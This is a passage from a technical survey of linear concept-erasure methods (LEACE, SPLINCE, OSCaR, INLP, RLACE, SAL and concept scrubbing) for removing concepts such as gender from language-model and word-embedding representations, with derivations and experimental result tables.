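| (0.5, 1) | −0.45 | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 0.45 | 80% |
| (0, 1) | −0.80 | (0, x₂) | 1.00 | 36% |
| (3, 1) | 0.96 | (3x₂, x₂) | 5.20 | 7% |

In the top row, SPLINCE equals LEACE. Protecting (0.5, 1) adds little distortion. In the third row, protection almost triples the distortion, even though the control direction is perpendicular to the target direction. The edit in that row becomes the orthogonal projection. The direction (3, 1) nearly coincides with the target, and protecting it causes 14 times as much distortion as LEACE.

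The last column equals 1 − c², as it would for LEACE or any other edit with this kernel, so protecting a covariance does not restore lost information. In the bottom row, the edit preserves the covariance between the first coordinate and Y, and therefore the average gap between the two classes of Y. But the coordinate is now 3x₂, and its standard deviation has risen from 1 to 3.

A frozen linear classifier only partly benefits from this. Its average scores for the classes of Y stay the same distance apart, so a threshold between them remains sensible, but individual scores may scatter much more widely. The scatter hardly grows when c is small, and SPLINCE then works as intended, but when c is close to 1 the classifier makes many more errors even though the constraint holds exactly.

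### Concepts whose directions nearly coincide

The stretching in the bottom row follows from a general limit. Let u and v again be the unit directions of the control and the target, with cosine ρ between them. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that keeps u and deletes v must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2).

The bound follows because the map sends u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to u, which has length 1. It therefore stretches that vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = ±1, no map can meet both requirements. For the direction (3, 1), whose cosine with the target is 0.95, the bound is 3.2, which is also the SPLINCE matrix's maximum stretch. Noise and unrelated concepts that lie along the stretched direction grow by the same factor.

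Accepting some error helps less than one might hope. Suppose the map may change u by a distance of at most δ, may leave at most a length ε of v, and may stretch no vector by more than K. Samanta and colleagues show that

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

If ρ = 0.99, the erasure removes the target completely, and it stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2, then the error on u is at least 0.72 times the length of u.

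SPLINCE has no solution for erasing feature B while protecting feature A in their small networks, because the covariances of A and B with the hidden vector lie on one line. As described earlier, the two features point in opposite directions, and erasing B with LEACE more than doubled the error on A. The average error over all 15 features other than B rose only from 0.0228 to 0.0270, so A was damaged far more than the average feature.

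Samanta and colleagues compared this with an intervention that kept the hidden vector fixed and retrained only the output weights, with an added penalty on the output for B. The error on A did not change, because each output has its own weights and training the output for B therefore cannot affect the output for A. A and B can be separated because the outputs are nonlinear. Each output cuts off negative values, so A and B can use opposite halves of the same line.

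Suppressing the output for B protects A perfectly but does not erase B from the hidden vector. After suppression, the network's output for B ranked a random input with B above a random input without it 50% of the time, which is chance. A new linear probe on the hidden vector still ranked them correctly 87% of the time. In the full set of 100 networks with opposite directions, restoring only the constant added to the output for B raised that output's ranking accuracy from 51% to 82%. Suppression is therefore an option when only the model's present answers matter, but removing B from the hidden vectors requires giving up A as well.

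### SPLINCE on last-layer vectors

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL, which differ from it only in range. They expected SPLINCE to differ more from the other two methods as the correlation between the two concepts increased.

To test this, they drew smaller training sets from Bias in Bios, varying how often professors were men and people in other professions were women. For each set, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors, erased gender from its last-layer vectors, and fitted a new logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They chose the strength of the penalty on separate validation data and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

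SPLINCE outperformed both alternatives, and it improved fairness in the highly imbalanced setting it was designed for. The advantage must come from the penalty on large weights, since the three methods would otherwise give identical predictions. SPLINCE keeps the profession signal large, so a classifier can use it with small weights.

SPLINCE has a more direct use in language models, because their last layer normally stays frozen. One experiment examined how Llama models choose between male and female pronouns after a profession word. The goal was to erase the gender stereotype attached to the profession while preserving its factual gender, which is part of the meaning of a word like "waitress". In a regression on both properties, each coefficient measures how strongly the model's choice depends on that property when the other is held fixed. Ideally, erasure would lower the stereotype coefficient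 and leave the factual one unchanged. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters conclude that SPLINCE removes the stereotype while preserving the factual information correlated with it.

In Llama 2 7B, however, the factual coefficient rose from 15.71 to 24.27 after SPLINCE, an increase of 54%. The constraint itself makes a rise likely. Let s be the model's preference for "he" over "she", and scale stereotype Z and factual gender Y to variance 1, with correlation ρ. The factual coefficient in a linear regression of s on both is

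β_Y = (Cov(s, Y) − ρ·Cov(s, Z)) / (1 − ρ²).

If s is a linear function of the edited vector, SPLINCE sets Cov(s, Z) to zero and leaves Cov(s, Y) unchanged. When the model originally followed the stereotype and the two properties are positively correlated, this raises β_Y, because the term subtracted in its formula was positive and is now zero. For example, if both covariances start at 1 and ρ = 0.5, the factual coefficient doubles from 0.67 to 1.33. The stereotype coefficient falls from 0.67 to −0.67, so at a given factual gender the model would lean against the stereotype.

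Whether this counts as preservation depends on what needed to be preserved. SPLINCE preserves the covariance, and greater reliance on factual gender is hardly a problem for someone who wants the model to choose "he" or "she" by a word's meaning. But the model's behaviour has changed, by about as much as if the coefficient had fallen from 15.71 to 7. This matters most to researchers who erase a concept to measure how much a model relied on it, because the edit has also altered the model's use of a second concept. A fair damage score would count movement away from the original coefficient in either direction.

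WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right one of two professions in a sentence, even when stereotypes favor the other. SPLINCE helped in only two of the three models tested. Keeping one label's covariance at the last layer evidently does not guarantee better answers on a task that depends on more than that label.

### OSCaR: separating two concepts without deleting either

All the edits so far erase the target concept from every vector, even when only its association with another concept is harmful. Removing gender bias should stop the word "doctor" from indicating a man, but "matriarch" should still indicate a woman. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how projection affects "matriarch". A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another gave a 97% probability that a sentence about a matriarch implies the same sentence about a woman. After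 projection removed the gender direction from the model's word embeddings, the probability fell to 16%.

OSCaR keeps gender in the embeddings but rotates the gender direction until it is perpendicular to the occupation direction. It estimates both directions from short word lists and changes vectors only in the plane they span, leaving the other d − 2 dimensions unchanged. In the experiments, the occupation direction stays fixed and the gender direction, estimated from "he" and "she", rotates. Each word vector's component in the plane rotates by an angle that depends on its position. If the two directions are 60° apart, the gender direction turns by 30°, a vector halfway between the two turns by 15°, and a vector along the occupation direction does not move. No vector changes length. Because the rotation angle varies between vectors, the edit is not an affine map.

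Dev and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off with pairs of sentences. About 1.9 million pairs link an occupation to a gender. For example, one sentence might say that a doctor bought a bagel and the other that a woman did. The correct judgement is neutral, since neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. Two further sets of about 47,000 pairs each contain valid gender information, such as that "lady" implies "woman" and contradicts "man". The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for two embeddings: GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word, and the input vectors of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Hard debiasing is a version of projection that exempts a list of gendered words.

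| Embeddings | Method | Neutral pairs | Valid implications | Valid contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | No edit | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| GloVe | Linear projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| GloVe | Hard debiasing | 32.7 | 89.1 | 75.2 |
| GloVe | INLP | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| GloVe | OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | No edit | 32.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| RoBERTa | Linear projection | 41.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
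| RoBERTa | Hard debiasing | 35.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| RoBERTa | INLP | 44.0 | 97.1 | 96.4 |
| RoBERTa | OSCaR | 58.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 |

On GloVe, OSCaR beats linear projection and hard debiasing in all three columns. INLP, which ran for 35 rounds, removes more of both the stereotype and the valid information than OSCaR does, so the choice between them depends on whether leftover stereotype or lost information is worse. OSCaR still leaves 59% of the neutral pairs misjudged and loses 13 points on valid contradictions. The comparison may favor INLP and hard debiasing, because their word lists overlap with the test words.

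The RoBERTa results are harder to interpret. Every method preserves almost all of the valid information, sometimes scoring higher than the unedited model, so these scores barely distinguish the methods. Dev and colleagues also continued to train all of RoBERTa's weights after the edit, including the edited vectors, so the large gain on neutral pairs reflects both the edit and the later training.

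OSCaR does not guarantee linear guardedness. A classifier can still read gender from the vector for "woman", as Dev and colleagues intend. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) note in *VERB* that OSCaR makes the concepts of gender and occupation perpendicular as a whole but does not remove every way to find an association between them. One direction cannot capture everything that distinguishes a nurse from an engineer, and the remaining differences may still have a gender component. On a standard test of association between occupation words and gender, where zero means no association, OSCaR lowered the score from 1.768 to 0.235, while linear projection lowered it to 0.618.

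### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, try to delete only directions that belong to the target concept. A classifier trained to detect grassland in photographs may use a cow's horns as evidence, because cows usually stand on grass. Removing that classifier's direction then also removes some information about the cow. Joint subspace estimation trains classifiers for the target and control concepts at the same time and requires their directions to be perpendicular.

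One pair of directions is rarely enough, since a concept can occupy several dimensions. The method therefore runs two nested loops:

1. Fit the two logistic regressions together, with perpendicular weights.
2. Project the control direction out of the working copy of the vectors and fit again. Repeat until no control direction remains, so that the latest target direction is perpendicular to all of those found for the control.
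3. Record this target direction, remove it, and start again from the first step with the control information restored.
4. Stop when the next candidate fails a statistical test, and apply an orthogonal projection that removes all recorded target directions.

The method counts a direction as part of the target only if it predicts the target better than a majority-class guess does and better than it predicts the control. INLP uses only the first condition. The second protects the control, but it also makes the method give up guardedness, because a direction that carries a lot of information about the control and a little about the target stays in the vectors.

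The simulated data in the paper make the conflict concrete. They have 20 coordinates, of which x₁ determines the target label and x₂ the control label. At a correlation of 0.8, these two have the same covariance matrix as the running example. The target label depends only on x₁, but because of the correlation it covaries with x₂ as well, in the ratio 1 to 0.8. The two methods should then do the following:

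- LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁).
- Joint subspace estimation, if it finds the true directions, maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂).

LEACE mixes x₁, the feature to be erased, with x₂, the protected feature, so that its output has no covariance with the target label in the fitting data. In new data where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, a linear regression on the output recovers 61% of the variance of x₂ and 39% of the variance of x₁. SPLINCE has the same kernel as LEACE and can output only multiples of the same mixture. Joint subspace estimation keeps all of x₂ and removes all of x₁, but a linear classifier can still predict the target from x₂ in the fitting data, where the two features are correlated.

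Experiments on these data agree with the calculation. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues regressed each original feature on the edited vectors in an uncorrelated test set. Only joint subspace estimation preserved the control feature, while INLP, RLACE and LEACE each removed part of it. LEACE also left information about the target feature, even though the target label was no longer predictable.

The minus sign in x₂ − 0.8x₁ may also explain an odd result on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. After INLP, LEACE or RLACE, classifiers for bird type did much worse on the common combinations than on the rare ones. In one image, a classifier trained after INLP treated the water background as evidence for a landbird. If the edited vector contains the background with a negative sign, a water background counts against a waterbird.

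On Waterbirds and on CelebA, where hair colour was the control and sex the target, joint subspace estimation gave higher worst-group accuracy than the other methods, especially at strong correlations. Its accuracy still fell as the correlation rose, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that estimation noise in finite samples is the cause. Another weakness is that the method assumes the two concepts' subspaces are perpendicular. The researchers argue that a high-dimensional space usually contains perpendicular parts of both concepts that predict the labels well, but this is impossible when two features lie on a single line, as A and B do in the small networks above.

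Joint subspace estimation had a less clear advantage on text. The task was to detect contradictions between paired sentences from MultiNLI while ignoring whether the second sentence ended in two exclamation marks. The researchers first tested BERT after fine-tuning it only on pairs without the exclamation marks, so erasing that concept should not have changed its answers. Joint subspace estimation was the only method that caused no loss of accuracy. When they fine-tuned BERT on data in which the exclamation marks correlated with contradiction, the method did about as well as LEACE and RLACE. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on such data makes the two concepts overlap in BERT's vectors.

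## Choosing how many dimensions to remove

LEACE and SPLINCE remove only the directions that covary with the target concept. In several older methods, the user or a stopping rule sets the number of dimensions to remove, and some of these methods remove hundreds when removing one would be enough to erase the concept.

### The minimum rank

For a concept with k classes, the cross-covariance matrix has k columns, one for each indicator variable Z_j. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so the indicators always add up to 1. A constant has no covariance with anything, which gives

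Cov(X, Z₁) + … + Cov(X, Z_k) = Cov(X, 1) = 0.

Each column therefore equals minus the sum of the others, so the columns span at most k − 1 dimensions. Two class means lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and k lie in a space of k − 1 dimensions. Some concepts can be erased by removing fewer than k − 1 dimensions. For example, if the means of "small", "medium" and "large" lie on one line, removing that line's direction makes all three equal.

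If an edit removes fewer dimensions than the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, its kernel cannot contain all the matrix's columns. At least two class means then still differ, and a linear classifier can use the difference. For example, if the means of three classes form a triangle, removing one dimension flattens it into a line segment, on which at most two of the means coincide.

### Why INLP removes more

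Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, which finds the directions to remove by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the target concept from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions of the classifier's weights with an orthogonal projection, so that its output no longer depends on the input.
3. Repeat with the projected vectors until a new classifier does no better than a majority-class guess.

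When a concept has two classes, each round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes one dimension. "Null It Out" used 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe embeddings and 300 rounds to remove it from BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies. Those 300 rounds removed 39% of BERT's 768 dimensions.

INLP needs many rounds because the best direction for predicting a concept is usually not the direction that separates the class means. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ_XX⁻¹σ, where σ is the cross-covariance with the concept, but guardedness requires removing σ itself. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) uses this difference to prove that INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions to remove.

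In the earlier example with two coordinates, Z covaries only with x₁, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8. The classifier's weights are then proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of x₂ cancels variation in x₁ that is unrelated to Z. Removing this direction leaves only the combination 0.8x₁ + x₂, which retains about 8% of the linearly predictable variance of Z. A second round removes this combination too, so no dimensions remain. LEACE prevents linear prediction of Z by removing one dimension, and it leaves x₂ intact.

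A direction covaries with gender only if it has some component along σ. The classifiers that INLP found in the 2020 experiments therefore all depend on the same difference between two means, and removing σ disables them all. The experiments seemed to show that dozens or hundreds of perpendicular directions encode gender because INLP kept finding new classifiers that could predict it.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that a single projection removing the difference between the class means guards gender against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP used in earlier experiments. Random projections after the first eight INLP rounds had about the same effect as further INLP rounds, so the later rounds probably do not remove subtler traces of gender.

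The collateral damage from the extra rounds varies. On GloVe, INLP raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. On the biographies, profession accuracy with BERT's vectors fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, even though Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the profession classifier after the edit.

### Correlated task features and the stopping rule

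Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP damages task features even under ideal conditions. They assume that the hidden vector has two separate parts, z_p, which holds only target-concept features, and z_m, which holds only task features. They also assume that z_p alone separates the concept's classes perfectly, so a classifier gains no accuracy by using z_m.

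A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. Kumar and colleagues prove that it will use the task features, z_m, if they also separate the concept's classes among those points, because giving z_m a little weight moves all of them farther from the boundary. Logistic regression has the same tendency, since on separable data it converges to the maximum-margin classifier with enough training.

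Suppose that gender and profession have one coordinate each, and that the gender classifier's weights are 0.8 for gender and 0.6 for profession. INLP's first projection turns the profession coordinate z_m into

z_m − 0.6·(0.8z_p + 0.6z_m) = 0.64z_m − 0.48z_p.

The output of a frozen profession classifier did not depend on gender before the edit, but now depends on it three quarters as strongly as on profession. Later projections cannot undo this mixing of gender and profession, and Kumar and colleagues show that enough projections can destroy all the information in the vector.

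To test this in practice, they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the target concept. They trained each one only on examples with the same concept label, such as sentence pairs without negation words. Correct erasure should leave the accuracy of such a classifier unchanged. There were four tasks:

- detecting contradictions in MultiNLI, with negation words as the target concept
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the target
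- judging the sentiment of a tweet, with the author's race as the target
- detecting number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the target

The experiments also varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in the data used to fit INLP, where 50% means no association. On MultiNLI, the frozen classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. On the two Twitter tasks, its accuracy fell below 60% at those levels. On the artificial sentences, its accuracy fell to chance at every level, including 50%, and fell faster when agreement was higher.

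LEACE would have caused some of this damage too. When the negation and task labels were uncorrelated, a probe on the MultiNLI classifier's vectors predicted negation only at chance, so the vectors held no linear trace of negation itself. When the labels were correlated, the cross-covariance would therefore point along the task direction alone, and LEACE would have erased the task too by removing that one dimension. But correlation cannot explain the collapse on the artificial sentences at 50% agreement, where INLP's repeated projections are the likely cause.

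Stopping earlier preserves accuracy but can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before the edit. A common rule is to stop INLP when task accuracy begins to fall. On the artificial sentences with 80% agreement, accuracy began to fall after six or seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the edit. Retraining the task classifier after every round delayed the first drop by two rounds and reduced the shift to about 10 points. Accuracy still eventually fell by more than 20% when agreement exceeded 80%.

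Waiting until no classifier can predict the concept is no safer on correlated data. As long as the task features survive, a classifier can use them to beat the majority-class guess, so INLP continues until they are gone. Kumar and colleagues propose a better check, which they call the spuriousness score:

|1 − A/A*|.

Here A is the task classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual association, and A* is the accuracy on those examples of a classifier that does not use the concept. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. A rise in this score after an edit is a sign of mixing, even if average accuracy has not changed.

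### Setting the rank in RLACE and SAL

RLACE, which trains its projection against a classifier, requires the user to choose the rank in advance. Because projections of a fixed rank do not form a convex set, RLACE searches a larger, convex set of matrices and then converts the result to a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues advise choosing the smallest rank that maximises the classifier's loss.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" found that removing one dimension was enough on GloVe. Gender accuracy fell from 100% to almost 50% at every rank tested, while INLP was still above chance after removing 20 dimensions. The paper also compared ranks 1 and 100 on Bias in Bios, after reducing BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions, and retrained the profession classifier after each edit. Always guessing the majority gender in that dataset is 53.5% accurate.

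| Vectors | Edit | Rank | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| BERT | RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| BERT | RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| BERT | INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| BERT | INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | None | 0 | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
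| BERT fine-tuned on professions | RLACE | 1 | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | RLACE | 100 | 54.3% | 85.0% | 0.115 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | INLP | 1 | 93.5% | 85.1% | 0.122 |
| BERT fine-tuned on professions | INLP | 100 | 53.0% | 85.0% | 0.113 |

Without fine-tuning, removing 99 unnecessary dimensions with RLACE lowered profession accuracy by only 1.6 points. INLP lowered it by 7.2 points at rank 100, so the choice of directions mattered more than their number. Gender classifiers trained on biographies can use clues about profession, which may be why removing INLP's directions did so much harm. After fine-tuning, no edit lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points, probably because information about profession then dominates the vectors.

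Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, set the rank of SAL from the singular values s₁, s₂, … of the cross-covariance matrix. These measure how strongly the vectors covary with the concept along successive perpendicular directions. The user picks a threshold α, and SAL removes the smallest number k of directions for which

s₁/s_{k+1} > α.

With singular values of 10, 4 and 0.5 and α = 5, SAL removes two directions and keeps the third. The third direction still leaks information about the concept, and the leak can be large despite the small singular value. If the vectors vary very little along a direction, even a small covariance there can make the concept easy to predict.

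In experiments, SAL had to remove two dimensions for concepts with two classes. Removing one dimension from GloVe left the accuracy of gender prediction at 100%, and removing two reduced it to 50.2%. SAL probably needed more than the k − 1 limit because the vectors did not have mean zero. It averages the products of vectors and labels, which gives the cross-covariance only when the vectors are centred. Without centring, the two columns of the resulting matrix are proportional to the class means, and the first direction SAL removes can lie close to the overall mean, which carries no information about gender.

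On Bias in Bios with BERT's vectors, removing a second dimension did not measurably reduce profession accuracy further. Accuracy fell from 80% to 78% whether one or two dimensions were removed. The gap in true-positive rate fell from 0.21 to 0.17 with one dimension removed and to 0.09 with two. INLP reduced the gap to 0.06, but profession accuracy fell to 69%.

Shao and colleagues also fitted the edits on 5,000 labelled tweets instead of 100,000, to test erasure with noisy estimates. They erased the author's race and measured accuracy at predicting sentiment. After INLP, sentiment accuracy fell from 72–76% to 57–59%. With so few examples, a classifier can separate the training labels partly by chance, so INLP probably removed many directions unrelated to race. Removing two dimensions with SAL lowered accuracy by at most one point, and the gaps in true-positive rate stayed within 0.01 of those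 obtained with all 100,000 tweets.

When a concept has many classes, noise can raise the rank of the estimated cross-covariance matrix. With k classes, the estimate usually has rank k − 1 even if the true rank is lower, so some of its directions may be pure noise. Removing them anyway is usually better. The RLACE results suggest that removing a few unnecessary dimensions does little damage, whereas missing a direction leaves the concept linearly readable.

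### The amnesic-probing experiment on BERT

The erasure rank can also change what researchers conclude about a model. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which measures how much a model relies on a concept by erasing it. They used INLP to erase concepts, and Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with both INLP and LEACE.

Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which had 18 classes such as noun and verb, from BERT's vectors. They took labelled English sentences from the Universal Dependencies dataset and gave each piece of a word the label of the whole word. They erased part of speech from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured BERT's accuracy and loss in predicting masked words. As a baseline, they removed a random 18-dimensional subspace.

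Each round of INLP removed 18 dimensions, one for each of the classifier's 18 part-of-speech classes, so twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions. A new linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing the majority class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, its maximum for 18 classes (k − 1 for k classes), and afterward no linear classifier could beat that guess.

The two methods also differed in the layer where erasing part of speech did the most damage. With INLP it was layer 6. With LEACE, BERT's performance changed only mildly up to layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. Because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, its damage is hard to attribute to one concept, and Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Linear probes predict part of speech best at earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to predict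 is not necessarily the one where erasing it does the most harm.

The random baseline is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 47% of the dimensions rather than 2%. Removing a random subspace of 360 dimensions would show how much of INLP's peak at layer 6 comes from the size of the edit alone. LEACE's peak may come late partly because later edits leave BERT fewer layers in which to reconstruct parts of speech from nonlinear traces. Six layers remain after an edit at layer 6, but only one after an edit at layer 11.

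### When extra dimensions are justified

Removing extra dimensions can erase traces of the concept that linear guardedness permits, such as a difference in spread between the classes. Suppose the vectors have mean zero along some direction in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. If both classes are normally distributed and equally common, a classifier that uses each vector's distance from zero along that direction is right 66% of the time, until the direction is removed.

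Avitan and colleagues do this with an edit called CovMatch, a rank-2 version of an earlier method, k-LEACE. It starts from the difference between the covariance matrices of the two classes:

ΔΣ = Σ₊ − Σ₋.

The difference in variance between the classes along any unit direction u is uᵀΔΣu. CovMatch removes the two leading eigenvectors of ΔΣ. Together, CovMatch and LEACE remove at most three of the vectors' 768 to 5,376 dimensions. Neither edit undoes the other, because a linear map keeps equal means equal and equal covariances equal.

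If the class covariances differ in more than two directions, removing two leaves a difference that a nonlinear classifier may still use. CovMatch can also damage a correlated control concept. If half of the women in a dataset are nurses and a tenth of the men are, a yes-or-no feature for "nurse" has a variance of 0.25 among women and 0.09 among men. The direction for "nurse" then contributes to ΔΣ, and CovMatch may remove part of it.

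Removing extra dimensions can also guard the target concept within each class of a control concept. The INLP experiment on the biographies had this goal, so each round trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. Each of the 28 professions has one difference between the mean vectors of women and men, so removing at most 28 directions guards gender within every profession, and removing one more also guards it over the whole dataset. INLP removed 300 directions with BERT, so this goal explains some of the extra rank, but far from all of it.

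Removing more linear directions is an inefficient way to stop nonlinear classifiers, which could still predict gender from GloVe embeddings after SAL had removed 30 directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead trains an orthogonal projection to make the classes' whole distributions similar. The user sets how many dimensions the projection keeps, and keeping fewer improves erasure but loses more information. Matching the distributions does not force the class means to be exactly equal, so the method first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

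*Shielded Representations* (2023) reports a similar trade-off for a method that repeatedly trains nonlinear classifiers and edits the vectors to counter them. The first iterations reduced bias substantially, while later ones reduced it little and task accuracy kept falling slowly. With such methods, it is reasonable to stop once bias levels off.

### Removing a direction only partly

An edit can also shrink a direction instead of deleting it. Shao and colleagues blend a projection P with the identity matrix:

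λP + (1 − λ)I, with λ between 0 and 1.

The factor λ plays the same role as the strength β in the steering experiments, but never exceeds 1. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the difference between the class means, while the mean squared change is only a quarter of that for full erasure.

In a test on Bias in Bios with frozen classifiers, accuracy fell for both gender and profession as λ increased. Once λ exceeded 0.4, profession accuracy fell much more sharply with INLP than with SAL.

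Partial removal does not achieve linear guardedness. For any λ below 1, the blended matrix is invertible, so a new linear classifier can recover everything by using larger weights. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest partial removal for systems that cannot be retrained and whose operators do not intend to recover the concept.

### A procedure for choosing the rank

The evidence favours starting at the minimum rank and adding dimensions only to remove a specific trace:

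1. If labels for an important control concept are available, fit the edit on data in which target and control are uncorrelated, for example by resampling. This keeps the control concept's mean difference out of the cross-covariance. The guarantee then applies to the balanced data, and in the original data the control concept will still help to predict the target.
2. Centre the vectors and remove the full column space of the cross-covariance matrix with LEACE. This takes at most k − 1 dimensions and requires no stopping rule.
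3. Test a new linear classifier on held-out data. If it still predicts the target, collect more labelled examples before adding dimensions, since the usual cause is an error in the estimated means.
4. Add dimensions only for a trace that matters in the application, such as a difference in covariance or a leak within one class of the control concept. Keep them only if they reduce that trace and control-concept accuracy stays within the damage budget.
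5. Compare the result with the removal of a random subspace of the same rank, and check accuracy on examples that break the usual association between target and control.
6. If a frozen model loses too much accuracy even at the minimum rank, reduce the strength λ, but only where nobody will train a new classifier on the edited vectors.

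## Choosing which layers and token positions to edit

A transformer, such as BERT or Llama, holds a hidden vector for every token at every layer. Even an edit whose kernel, range and rank suit the concept changes only the vectors it is applied to. The concept remains in the others, and later layers can use them to restore it. Editing more layers and positions helps prevent this, but each additional edit does further damage.

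### How later layers restore an erased concept

Each transformer layer has two parts. Self-attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the hidden vector h_i at position i. In simplified form, attention adds

a_i = Σ_j α_ij V h_j,

where V is a fixed matrix and α_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j.

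Suppose an edit erases gender from the last token of "The waitress said that" and from no other token. If the attention weights did not depend on the input, the covariance of a_i with the target concept would be

Cov(a_i, Z) = Σ_j α_ij V Cov(h_j, Z).

Erasing gender only at the last token position zeroes only that token's own term in the next attention step's sum. The vector for an earlier token such as "waitress" still covaries with gender, so attention copies gender information back to the last position unless the value matrix V removes it or the attention weight on "waitress" is zero.

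Attention can restore a linearly erased concept Z even when every token at a layer is edited. If attention weights were fixed, the output would be a weighted sum of the edited vectors and would not covary with Z. But the weights depend on the vectors, so attention multiplies one function of the vectors by another, and a product can covary with Z even when neither factor does. For example, let A and B be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z indicate whether they agree. Neither A nor B covaries with Z, but their product is +1 exactly when they agree. Feed-forward layers are also nonlinear and can restore a concept in the same way at a single position.

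An erased concept can become linearly decodable again almost immediately. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses LEACE to erase the linear signal for an object's spatial extent after the first layer of a transformer for astronomical data. After the next attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in spatial extent, compared with 91.2% without the edit. The probes cannot show whether the network recomputed the old representation or built a different one. The collateral damage to another property, redshift, was only partly repaired. The edit lowered the probe's score for redshift by 0.105, and about half of that loss (0.054) remained at the end of the encoder.

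Erasure at a single layer can also have little effect. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests LEACE at each of BERT's 12 layers, using pairs of sentences that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Erasing negation reduced the distance between such pairs by only 3% at layer 3 and 10% at layer 11. Erasing sentiment reduced it by 3% at layer 3 and 7% at layers 9 and 11. Random edits of matched size changed the distances by less than 1%. The effect was larger in later layers, as in the amnesic-probing experiment on part of speech.

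### Concept scrubbing

To close the routes between layers, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing:

1. Convert the fitting text into the input vectors of the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE on these vectors and the concept labels.
3. Apply the edit to the vectors immediately.
4. Run the edited vectors through the layer to obtain the next layer's input.
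5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last layer.

An edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer, and with them the cross-covariance that the later edits must remove. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model and then switching them on together is simpler, but it can leave some of that cross-covariance in place. Suppose that in the unedited model the concept covaries only with the first coordinate at layer 2. After scrubbing at layer 1, layer 2 receives only what layer 1 has rebuilt, which may covary with the concept along (0.3, 0.4). An orthogonal projection fitted on the unedited model removes the first coordinate and leaves the 0.4 in the second. LEACE fitted on the unedited model also uses the wrong mean, which shifts every vector by a constant amount for no benefit.

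Sequential fitting takes more computation or storage. Storing the vectors of the whole fitting set between steps required up to 500 GB in these experiments. Recomputing them for each layer avoids that storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Damage can build up because each layer receives vectors that earlier edits have changed. If every edit removed 2% of a control concept's signal and the losses multiplied, the concept would keep only 52% after 32 layers. Networks can repair some damage, as the redshift result suggests, but they can also amplify it when a layer receives inputs unlike those in training. Keeping each edit small therefore matters more in scrubbing than when editing a single layer. Belrose and colleagues note that INLP, which removes many dimensions each time, turns a transformer's output into gibberish when applied at several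 layers.

### The part-of-speech experiment on LLaMA and Pythia

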